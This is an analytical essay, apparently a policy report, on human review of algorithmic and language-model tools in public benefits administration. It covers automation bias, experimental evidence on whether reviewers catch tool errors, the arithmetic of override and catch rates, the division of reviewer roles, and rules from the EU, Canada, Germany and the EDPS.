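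There are good reasons for such a rule. Avola applies benefits law that people have translated into code and legal experts have validated, so a caseworker who departs from its output without a good reason may be departing from the law. The municipality also has to treat similar applicants alike. And written reasons for departures can show the developers where the program goes wrong. In its advice on training, EDPS itself says that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output, but it doesn't mention explaining why they accepted one.

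These reasons assume that the program is usually right, and the municipality's own documents do little to support that. De Troya and colleagues obtained its fundamental rights assessment, which showed that the municipality did not track error rates. The assessment called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The developer may well test Avola more rigorously than this suggests. But even correct rules can produce a wrong result from old data, and an ombudsman's researcher suggested that the registers Avola relies on might contain outdated entries. If they did, a caseworker would be right to depart from the resulting recommendation, and a colleague who accepted it would have more to explain.

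The effect on an official also depends on how much work it takes to justify a departure from the tool's recommendation. If a justification takes ten minutes in an office that allows 11 minutes for each case, five departures a day would add 50 minutes of work, more than the time for four cases. A one-line reason would hardly discourage anyone. But if quality staff check only departures, an official can avoid scrutiny altogether by agreeing with the tool.

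An office could remove most of this imbalance by asking officials in every case which pages of the file support the result, and by not accepting "I agree with the tool" as an answer. Quality staff could then check decisions that follow the tool's proposals as well as those that depart from them.

### Forming a view before seeing the output

An official who starts with a proposal to refuse may read the file mainly for reasons to refuse. Some offices could therefore ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's output. EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent, because comparing the two views helps to detect automation bias. It adds that clinicians in some AI-assisted radiology are encouraged to judge first, and that this can reduce the bias. But it treats the order of work as an open question, listing it among those that auditors should investigate.

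When two people have to approve a decision, the EDPS distinguishes between having one check the other's work and having both judge separately. The main advantage of judging separately is that the first judgement doesn't influence the second. The same applies to a tool and an official. If they separately reach different results, somebody should look at the case again, as the official may have missed something the tool found.

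Hiding only the proposed outcome would not have helped Ms A. The official would have read the summary, seen a single tenant with two bedrooms and no medical need, and written "refuse" before learning that the tool agreed. The city would then have had two opinions that looked independent but came from the same incomplete summary. For the review to add anything, the official has to form a view from the file before reading the summary.

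This takes away most of the time the tool was supposed to save. If an official with 40 cases a day did it for only one in ten, reading those four files would take four hours, leaving just under six minutes for each of the other 36 cases. The city would learn how often a fresh reader disagrees with the tool, but unless it hired more staff, officials would review the other cases less well.

A quicker method is to form questions first instead of a complete view. Before opening the summary, the official lists the facts that would change the result, such as a higher income or a medical need, and searches the file for each one. In Ms A's case, a search for medical documents would probably have found page 41 within a few minutes. The method works less well when the file is hard to search or nobody thought to list the decisive fact.

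Judging first has other weaknesses. People can become attached to their first view, so an official who has already written "refuse" might dismiss a correct proposal to grant. Holt could type "refuse" for every single tenant with two bedrooms and be right most of the time. A radiologist can look at an image again much faster than an official can read 60 pages, so a benefit found in radiology may not carry over to a housing office.

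The city could test this itself. For a month, half of its officials would read the file before the tool's output, and the other half would read the output first. Both groups would get the same number of cases and the same planted omissions. The city should then compare how many omissions each group found and how long each took. If the group that read the file first did better only because it spent more time, the city could get the same benefit by lowering the daily target.

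## Whether reviewers catch the tool's errors

Anyone who requires an official to check a tool's output assumes that the official will find a useful share of its errors. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight, among them laws, bills and official guidance. As he reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), they rarely cite evidence that it works, and those that do discuss research mostly express doubts. His argument against them has four steps:

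1. People can't reliably do the checking that these policies ask of them.
2. Policies that require it therefore make faulty tools look safe enough to use.
3. They also shift the blame for a tool's errors from the people who chose it to the front-line staff who use it.
4. An authority should therefore have to justify a tool, and prove that the planned review works, before adopting it.

Much of this depends on the claim that people can't do the checking, which is also the easiest part to test.

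### What policies ask of a reviewer

Policies that call for meaningful review usually require reviewers to have the authority to override the tool, to understand it and to weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that none of this reliably improves decisions. American judges, for example, may depart from risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

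Understanding the tool doesn't seem to help much either. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Even people who don't simply defer to a tool may give more weight to whatever it measures. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score paid more attention to risk and less to other considerations.

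Even if most of this is right, a reviewer can still be worth having. One who catches only four errors in ten is unreliable but still helps the four people affected. It is also not clear that the judges' overrides were mistakes. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may know something that the tool doesn't take into account, or may have a different view of how much risk is acceptable. Whether the override counts as a mistake therefore depends partly on how many people one thinks should be in jail. It is much harder to defend treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score.

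Green also objected that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. The ICO's draft guidance has since offered five criteria for it, which partly answers his objection. But an official could meet all five and still miss most of the tool's errors, so the criteria don't resolve his doubts about whether review works.

### Experiments with officials and other professionals

Research on how people use automated advice describes two opposite mistakes. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the tool raised no alarm, as Ms A's official did. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct advice. According to the literature review in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it.

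Experiments with public-sector decisions have found selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it matches what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert predictions.

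Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The Netherlands had just had a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants unusually careful. If so, the result is weak evidence of how they behave when there has been no recent scandal.

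Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought*, tested selective adherence with Dutch police officers, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. This is reassuring when an experienced officer's intuition is right and the tool is wrong. It would not have helped Ms A, because an official's first thought about a single tenant with two bedrooms would be to refuse, as the tool proposed.

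The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals would correct a tool that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, either to hire for the addition task or to lend money to. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their choices had performed.

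Some of the professionals decided alone. Others got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, or a "fair" one, which didn't. The researchers showed them which characteristics their AI favoured, and told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so the warning seems to have achieved little. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one candidate well above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Following the AI throughout would have earned most of them significantly more money.

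The professionals rejected nearly half of the tool's clear recommendations, but the recommendations still influenced their decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men with similar characteristics. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI's bias led professionals to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italian candidates.

The JRC's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the point about prevention well, but the evidence that oversight perpetuates discrimination is more mixed. Participants' own preferences, such as Germans' preference for Germans, influenced their choices, but no more with an AI than without one.

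None of the participants was deciding as an official, and only a few euros were at stake. They saw just six characteristics of each candidate and, unlike a housing official, had no file to check for facts the tool had missed. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh a recommendation, but not whether they would find such facts.

Other experiments suggest that people rely too much on AI recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The participants' choices followed the bias in the recommendations. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could neither identify nor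 improve incorrect recommendations.

These results are hard to combine into one catch rate because the tasks differed, as did what the participants knew about the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will tend to accept or reject advice. An authority would therefore be unwise to apply a figure from a hiring experiment to its own housing office.

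The experiments also tested predictions and recommendations, which a participant can compare with the facts on the screen. A language model's summary can be wrong because it omits a fact, which then isn't on the screen. A trial using summaries with facts deliberately left out would come closer to Ms A's case.

### Child welfare, policing and the errors staff noticed

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from the records of a working system. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a family's risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare how staff responded to correct and wrong ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This finding weakens Green's argument, and Green acknowledges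 that staff overrode many of the errors even though the county required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override.

The hotline workers could compare the score with what they had heard from the caller about the family. Ms A's official had only a summary and a draft based on it. The finding is therefore good evidence that reviewers with independent information catch errors, but much weaker evidence that reviewers who see only the tool's output do. The scores produced by a technical fault may also have looked odd in a way that a tool's ordinary mistakes don't.

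Police in London did less well with live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. According to Green, officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. The officers too had independent information, since they could see the person, but comparing a stranger's face with a photograph is hard.

Caseworkers don't always correct a tool openly. In a review of earlier research on child welfare, Moon and colleagues describe workers who recognised a tool's limitations and either overrode its recommendations or changed what they entered to get a different result. Changing the inputs may protect a family from a bad score, but the log then shows a plausible result and an official who agreed with it, so the people who maintain the tool never learn that it went wrong.

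### Why a low override rate proves so little

How often reviewers override the tool can be a misleading measure of their work, but it is easy to collect because a computer can count overrides without anyone reopening a case. Some official guidance encourages its use by warning that decisions should count as solely automated if humans agree with an algorithm too often.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Imagine two offices where officials override 1% of the tool's proposals, and all their overrides are correct.

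| | Office with a good tool | Office with a bad tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate | 1.25% | 20% |
| Share of errors that officials catch | 80% | 5% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0.25% | 19% |

The two offices would look identical in a monthly report that listed only overrides, even though one has a good tool and alert staff and the other lets nearly one wrong decision in five go out.

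A low override rate is ambiguous in real institutions too. The chairs of the National Endowment for the Humanities rarely rejected their council's advice, and Fox rarely if ever overruled ChatGPT, but only the chairs had good reason for their trust. In the Polish job centres, where managers discouraged changes, a low rate would reflect that pressure more than the accuracy of the categories. Staff also lower the override rate when they change the inputs until the tool gives the result they want, although they are not passively accepting its output.

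A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The professionals in the JRC experiment often went against the AI and gained nothing by it. Green adds that policymakers who distrust a tool enough to expect frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

To interpret an override rate, an authority needs to know how often the tool was wrong in the same period. It can have experienced staff decide some complete cases without seeing the tool's output, then compare the results. Even without this comparison, a sudden change in the rate is a useful warning. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in the month after the city raises the daily target, someone should ask whether the tool has improved or reviewers have stopped checking its output.

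### When a reviewer makes things worse

Reviewers can also replace a correct result with a wrong one. Whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool errs, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If every caught error leads to a correct decision, the share of wrong decisions after review is:

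*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term before the plus sign counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the term after it counts the errors the reviewer added.

As an invented example, suppose Ms A's city decides 10,000 cases a year with a tool that errs in 5% of them. The city's officials catch 40% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct outputs. The tool gets 500 cases wrong, of which the officials correct 200 and miss 300. They also wrongly change 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs. The city therefore makes 395 wrong decisions, so review lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.95%.

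This improvement is smaller than a catch rate of 40% suggests, because unnecessary changes cancel almost half of the benefit. Reviewers correct as many errors as they add when *c* equals (1 − *e*)*f*/*e*, which is 19% with these values. If the officials caught fewer than 19% of the errors, the city would make fewer mistakes by sending out the tool's proposals without review.

The tool's error rate makes a large difference. In the table, only the tool's error rate varies; the officials always catch 40% of its errors and make 1% of its correct results wrong.

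| Tool's error rate | Error rate after review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% | 4% |
| 5% | 3.95% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.59% | 99% |

The officials who greatly improve a bad tool's results make a very good tool's results worse. If the city bought a better tool and left its review procedure unchanged, review could start to do more harm than good. The city could keep review but ask officials to change a result only when they can point to a page of the file that contradicts it. If this reduced wrongful changes from 1% to 0.1%, officials reviewing the tool with a 1% error rate would need to catch only about 10% of its errors to offset their wrongful changes.

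The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. If the city wrongly grants a supplement, it loses some money, but if it wrongly refuses one, a tenant may lose her home. A cautious reviewer who prevents many wrongful refusals could be worth having even if the total number of errors rises a little. People may also want an official to consider their case for reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting somebody to listen to them.

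An average catch rate can also hide a serious gap. Suppose half of the tool's errors are wrong figures and half are missing documents. Officials who notice 80% of the wrong figures and none of the missing documents have a catch rate of 40%. By the formula, the officials would be useful overall, but they would still refuse Ms A.

### Errors that nobody sends to a reviewer

Reviewers can't catch errors in cases they never see. To save time, an office might run a language model several times and have a person check only the cases where the answers differ. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) provides evidence of what this procedure would miss. Yorke had eight versions of a GPT-4o set-up sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister in Parliament into 21 policy topics, then compared the results with human coders' labels. The versions differed in details on which organisations might reasonably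 differ, such as whether the instructions included examples.

All eight versions performed about equally well, matching the human labels in 68.2% to 70.3% of cases, but they disagreed with each other on 24.3% of the questions. A reviewer who looked only at these disagreements would have seen many of the errors. But on 191 questions, about one in five of their unanimous answers, all eight versions gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The office's reviewer would have seen none of these. Some of them may not be errors, because the human label was debatable.

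Yorke also simulated a rule that sends an output to a person when the model's numerical score for its label falls below 0.99. Depending on the version, the rule would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs for review, or from about 11 questions to almost 500. This range doesn't purely reflect the model's confidence, because in versions where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the procedure could pick up a score from before the final answer.

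No reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have found. Sorting parliamentary questions is also a very different task from summarising a housing file. But the result matters for any office that uses a confidence score to decide what people check. A technical choice by the supplier could change the reviewers' workload and which errors they have a chance to catch, without anyone in the office deciding to change either.

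### False security, blame and proof before adoption

Weak review does more damage when people don't know it is weak, and Green argues that requiring a reviewer reassures people about tools they would otherwise question. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court knew about the program's possible errors and biases, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them and required a list of concerns to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

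Green finds this circular. The score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to influence a sentence.

But Green's examples don't show what would have happened without the promise of a reviewer. Some authorities might have rejected the tool, while others would have used it with no one checking. A rule can also require both review and other safeguards, as Canada does for its riskiest systems. Green's criticism applies most clearly where the reviewer is the only safeguard.

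He also argues that oversight rules let leaders take credit for a tool while their staff take the blame, a pattern close to Elish's moral crumple zone. After police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief called the investigation "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet he had put the system's error rate at 96%, and his department had chosen to use the system.

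The chief had a point, however. The match was clearly wrong, and an officer who arrests someone on such a match alone has done poor work, whatever the quality of the software. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. An authority can discipline a careless reviewer and still hold its leaders to account for buying a bad tool. But the leaders usually decide who investigates the failure, so Green's worry is reasonable.

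Green proposes institutional oversight in place of what he calls human oversight. For high-stakes uses, an authority would first have to explain in writing why the tool is appropriate, and have evidence that people can oversee it and that using it improves their decisions. Developers would test the combination of person and tool on laypeople in a laboratory, then on practitioners. The authority would publish the report, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it. It would keep monitoring how staff use the tool, because their behaviour can change over time.

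How much the tool may do depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. In Ms A's city, adding up income and comparing it with a limit takes little discretion, so a program that had passed rigorous tests could do most of it. Judging a medical need takes considerably more, so Green would leave it to people by default. He would allow a tool to help only if it was well tested and research showed that it improved their decisions, which would exclude a tool that loses consultants' letters.

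The main difficulty with requiring proof first is that existing practice never had to pass such a test. Tired officials also overlook letters when they work without the tool, and a slow approval process harms people who wait months for a decision. Green partly answers this by asking whether the tool improves on human decisions rather than whether it is perfect. But a small town may lack the money and staff to run experiments, and its supplier may replace the model soon after they end. Towns could share their results, although a finding from an office with 15 cases a day may not apply to one with 40.

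Walter makes the narrower demand that authorities use human monitors only where there is proof, for the case in question, that the monitors prevent harmful outcomes. Taken alone, this could lead a city to remove an ineffective reviewer and keep the tool. Green expressly rejects that outcome. Under his proposal, a city that can't show that its officials catch errors would have to change the process or do without the tool.

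### What has helped reviewers

In laboratory tests, the most promising change has been to make people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and Green cites two studies in which it improved how people worked with algorithms. But most of the evidence comes from short experimental tasks rather than 60-page files, and an improvement doesn't mean that people found all the errors.

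Training helps with some parts of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations have been less effective. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a test of text, visual and combined explanations for a predictive policing system, with retired police officers and ordinary users. The combined version made the officers trust the system more without improving their decisions. None of the explanations helped people trust the system only as much as it deserved. Selten and colleagues similarly found that serving officers' trust didn't depend on explanations.

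The explanation for Ms A's refusal would probably have been that she lives alone, has two bedrooms and has no recorded medical need. These points all follow from the summary, and giving them would have made the refusal more convincing.

Several other ideas are reasonable but have less evidence. Green lists some directions that researchers still need to evaluate, including tools that support a decision without recommending one and more structured ways of working. He also includes written justification and supervisor approval for overrides, although authorities already use them. In interviews after the JRC experiment, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, but their experiment didn't test either.

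Feedback would be hard to provide in a housing office. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but an official who wrongly refuses a supplement may hear nothing more from the tenant. The city would have to reopen some finished cases and tell the officials what they had missed.

The evidence from Allegheny County is valuable because it comes from a working office where real families were affected. But the fault in the scores was an accident, and nobody had varied the staff's training, workload or access to information to see what difference each made. The study therefore shows that these workers could often recognise a faulty score, but not which of their working conditions another authority would need to copy.

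## Who should review what

Ms A's caseworker and the official who signed her refusal may each have relied on the other to compare the summary with the file. Just giving them more time might not have changed that. An authority therefore has to decide who checks what before it can usefully assess how well they do it.

The table shows one way to divide the work. The system owner is the named official who answers for the whole tool, including its purpose, testing, monitoring and withdrawal. The second reviewer checks a case again without knowing the first reviewer's result.

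| Role | Can see | Must check | May stop | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The file and the tool's output | That the whole file went into the tool | The use of a bad output in this case | Team manager |
| Reviewer | The file, the output and the rule | The output against the file, and the file against the output | The draft, until someone corrects it | Decision-maker |
| Decision-maker | The file, the draft and the reviewer's notes | That the evidence supports the outcome and the reasons | The decision | Review bodies and courts |
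| Second reviewer | The same file, but not the first result | The case from the beginning | The decision, until someone settles the disagreement | A manager outside the first reviewer's team |
| Team manager | Workloads and results across the team | That staff have the time and skill to review | The flow of new cases to the team | Head of the authority |
| System owner | Logs, samples and complaints from all teams | How often the tool fails, and in which cases | The tool, for everyone | Head of the authority |
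| Head of the authority | The owner's reports, the budget and the staffing | Whether to use the tool at all | The tool or the whole project | Elected council or parliament |
| Supplier | The design and test results, but usually no case files | That each version works as promised | The release of a faulty version | The authority, under the contract, and regulators |

A small town can give several of these roles to one person. The town loses little if the official who decides a case also runs the tool, provided that official has read the file. But the second reviewer has to be someone else, preferably someone whose promotion doesn't depend on the first reviewer. Making the team manager the system owner is also unwise, because the owner may have to report that the manager's targets are causing errors.

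People's power to stop something should roughly match what they can see. A caseworker can tell when a summary is bad and should be free to discard it without asking anyone. The tool's owner has evidence from many cases and should decide whether every team stops using it. But a caseworker who finds three bad summaries in one morning shouldn't have to keep using the tool while waiting for the owner to reply. The office could let any caseworker pause it for their own team until the owner has looked into the problem.

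Suppliers need particular attention because much of what they owe an authority depends on the contract. If the city wants to be told about known errors, or notified before the supplier replaces the language model, it has to ask for this when it buys the tool. BMDS's *KI-Guide* (2025), a planning guide from Germany's federal digital ministry, recommends settling early who is responsible for what when an outside developer hands over a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary software when needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and the right to let outsiders audit it.

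### Who should have found the letter

The reviewer should have caught the missing letter, and in Ms A's office the caseworker was the best person to review the summary. The caseworker had all 60 pages at hand when the summary arrived and could have phoned Ms A with a question. Since the tool had written the summary, the caseworker would not have been reviewing their own work.

Checking the summary against the file takes time, but a list of documents would make it faster. The office's filing system could print one line for each document, and the caseworker would mark whether the summary used it. Bank statements would fill most of the list, so a line such as "hospital consultant, one page, not used" would stand out. The filing system should produce the list because a language model that omits a document from the summary could also omit it from the list.

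The official was the next person who could have noticed the mistake. The official had 11 minutes, which was too little time to repeat the caseworker's whole check, but could have asked who had looked for the medical evidence described as missing in the draft. With the list, finding the letter on page 41 would have taken less than a minute.

Having the caseworker find the consultant's letter does not give them too much responsibility, because finding it is part of sifting the evidence, which staff may do under the *Morgan* cases. Only the official can decide whether the letter proves that Ms A needs a second bedroom.

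The people in the remaining roles could not have seen Ms A's letter, though some could have made its loss less likely. The team manager set, or at least passed on, the target of 40 cases a day. The system owner, if the city had one, should have tested whether the tool drops short documents from long files. The supplier could have run the same test before selling the tool.

### Why one caseworker can't see a pattern

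Suppose a tool omits a decisive document from one file in 200, in an office where 20 caseworkers each prepare ten cases a day. Even a caseworker who notices every omission will find only about one a month. Each one looks like an accident, so the caseworker adds the missing fact and moves on. But across the office, the tool omits about one decisive document every working day.

To find the pattern, someone has to collect the corrections from all 20 caseworkers and notice, for example, that most of the missing documents are one page long. This takes access to the tool's logs, some knowledge of statistics and time away from daily cases, and even an excellent housing caseworker may have none of these.

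The system owner can't replace the caseworker either. The owner may know that one file in 200 has a decisive omission without knowing that Ms A's is one of them. The owner usually also lacks the legal power to grant her the supplement.

Those who chose a tool may judge its results generously, which is another reason to use different people. Someone outside the project should do at least part of the system review, especially before launch, when Green's institutional oversight would require proof that the tool and its reviewers are effective.

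Case review and system review depend on each other. Caseworkers have to report the omissions they correct, and they probably won't if the form takes ten minutes. When the owner finds a fault, somebody has to look for people it has already harmed. The owner can list the cases that may be affected, but an official with the power to decide has to reopen them.

### What the rules require

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't specify their number or position, and Article 26(3) leaves authorities free to organise their own staff for this purpose. A city could make every caseworker an overseer or appoint one person for the whole tool. A single overseer might monitor the tool well and still never open Ms A's file.

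Canada's Directive separates case review from system review more clearly. It makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person whom the head of the department names, responsible for assessing, testing and monitoring the system and for training staff. The system owner is therefore normally a senior official who also answers for the service, rather than someone in the IT department. Other duties depend on the system's impact level. In the 2023 text, with the details on peer review from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they are:

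| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in each case | None required | None required | Intervention during the process and the final decision | Intervention during the process and the final decision |
| Peer review of the system | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Approval before launch | None required | None required | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

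*Progress on AI in government* reports that the Government of Canada amended the Directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability. A Government of Canada (2024) consultation draft had proposed that anyone named in place of the assistant deputy minister must be a "senior official". Seniority matters because a junior project manager can hardly stop a tool that the head of the department has publicly announced.

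Departments use a questionnaire to determine a project's level. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk questions were worth up to 126 points, and a department that earned at least 80% of the safeguard points could deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 66 risk points would score 52%, which is level III. The deduction would lower this to 56.1 points, or 45%, which is level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

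This has some logic, because good safeguards reduce the risk. But many of the questions about safeguards concern consultation, data quality and privacy, and a department could do well on these without anyone checking individual cases. The instructions also told departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they didn't know the right one, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk would lower the score. The newer version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 106 questions instead of 85, so the same project might now get a different result.

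Peer reviewers first check the answers and confirm the level. They should have at least five years' relevant experience or a comparable mix of education and experience, and should preferably come from outside the department. The guide warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. The reviewers' report goes to the assistant deputy minister before launch, and the department must publish it or a plain-language summary.

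Peer reviewers might still have missed the fault in Ms A's tool. They assess the documentation and don't necessarily reproduce the outputs, so they would learn about dropped letters only if the department had tested for them or the reviewers asked for such a test. A later change can also introduce the fault. The Government of Canada's scope guide requires a new assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, but not when retraining leaves them largely unchanged. The system owner is the obvious person to judge which kind of change a supplier's update is.

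BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, the German federal guidelines of March 2025, divide duties between the authority and its staff. The head of the authority decides whether to use AI and which systems to use. The authority defines the purpose of each system and weighs the effort of checking its output against the gain in quality. Employees must use their own expertise to check the output before using it, and they are as responsible for AI-assisted work as for any other work. The employee makes the final check and the decision, and remains responsible for it, unless legislation allows full automation. Legislation can allow this only for decisions that involve no discretion or judgement.

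Under this division, the employee remains responsible for the result even if the head of the authority decides that thorough checking costs too much, much as under the broader reading of Italy's Article 14. It would be fairer if the head had to answer for the errors that the chosen level of checking was likely to miss.

The guidelines let employees judge how much of the original to check, depending on how they will use the summary. Using a summary to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit should require a thorough check. The guidelines also require a label on AI-generated content that an employee passes on unchecked, even within the authority. If Ms A's summary had carried this label, the official would have known that nobody had compared it with the file.

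BMDS's later guide is less clear. It suggests that responsibility for decisions can lie with developers, operators or decision-makers, as long as the authority defines it. An authority can make developers answer for a tool's design and testing, but naming them in a project plan doesn't give them the legal power to refuse Ms A's supplement.

### What reviewers need from their managers

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is more detailed about what an organisation owes its reviewers. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves and find gaps. EDPS expressly did not design it as a formal compliance test, so the results don't prove that an institution has obeyed or broken the law.

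The checklist would give the people who supervise a system "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without risking reprisals. This goes further than letting a caseworker pause the tool for one team. Supervisors could act quickly because they wouldn't have to persuade a manager while bad letters go out. But in an office where the tool prepares every case, a false alarm could delay everyone's payments. Staff will be reluctant to stop the tool unless the office can work without it for a few days. The EDPS also wants organisations to test periodically how well staff decide without the system.

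Reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. Ms A's office set a minimum instead. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the maximum for an eight-hour day is 16 cases. EDPS leaves the number to the organisation, so a manager could set a maximum of 40 and still meet this criterion.

The EDPS recommends regularly planting errors to keep reviewers attentive, as long as the tests don't harm anyone or make reviewers perform worse. The organisation should record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond each time. In a benefits office, the system owner would be better placed than the team manager to run these tests. Staff who think a test will count against them in their appraisal may look for planted errors and neglect the ordinary ones.

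Some other items on the checklist could do harm if managers applied them mechanically. The checklist lists override frequency and average reaction time as measures, and a manager could turn either into a target. It also recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. This is sensible for privacy, but a designer who didn't know about the medical exception might hide hospital letters from the officials who decide on housing supplements.

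After a failure, the checklist calls for a root-cause analysis instead of a search for a scapegoat. In Ms A's case, the analysis would begin by asking why the official didn't open the file. The official had 11 minutes, the time allowed by the target. Perhaps the city set that target because it had counted on the tool to save time. It may have done so because its pilot measured speed but not omissions. Each answer leads to a different person and a different remedy, and disciplining the official would fix none of these causes.

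This approach can also protect people who deserve criticism, such as the manager who launched the tool despite the testers' warning. An analysis of causes should name such a choice as a cause. The checklist doesn't specify who should lead the analysis. Neither the manager who set the target nor the owner who tested the tool should lead it, because both might find it convenient to blame the official and look no further.

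### How many cases people can check

If a national benefits office handles 600 cases a day and a proper check takes an average of 30 minutes, checking every case takes 300 staff hours a day, or 37.5 eight-hour shifts. An office with only 15 officials could have each of them sign 40 decisions a day, but they couldn't properly check every case, even if the office's manual required it.

A random sample takes much less work and can reveal whether the tool has a systemic fault. If the fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one of them is:

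1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the fault affects 2% of cases, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty case, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But the reviewer also has to recognise the fault. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers notice 40% of the faulty cases they review.

| Cases in the sample | Staff time | Chance that it contains the fault | Chance that a reviewer notices it |
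|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 hours | 64% | 33% |
| 150 | 75 hours | 95% | 70% |
| 400 | 200 hours | Over 99% | 96% |

An office that checked 150 cases a week would need about two full-time reviewers. To find the fault reliably, it could enlarge the sample or choose reviewers who notice more. Finding one faulty case may also not be enough, since a single missing letter looks like an accident. A sample of 150 has an 80% chance of containing at least two faulty cases.

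EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for logs. In the national office, that would be 60 cases a day, more than enough to find a common fault within a week. In a town with 20 cases a week, it would be two cases, with a 4% chance of including the fault. The chance of finding a fault depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample, so a small town should check a larger share of its cases or combine its results with those of other towns that use the same tool.

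A targeted sample can detect a fault with far fewer cases if the fault is concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 5% of applicants have a medical need and the tool drops the evidence from 40% of their files, so that the fault again affects 2% of all cases. A random sample of 150 would contain only seven or eight medical cases. A sample of ten medical cases would have a 99% chance of including at least one with missing evidence.

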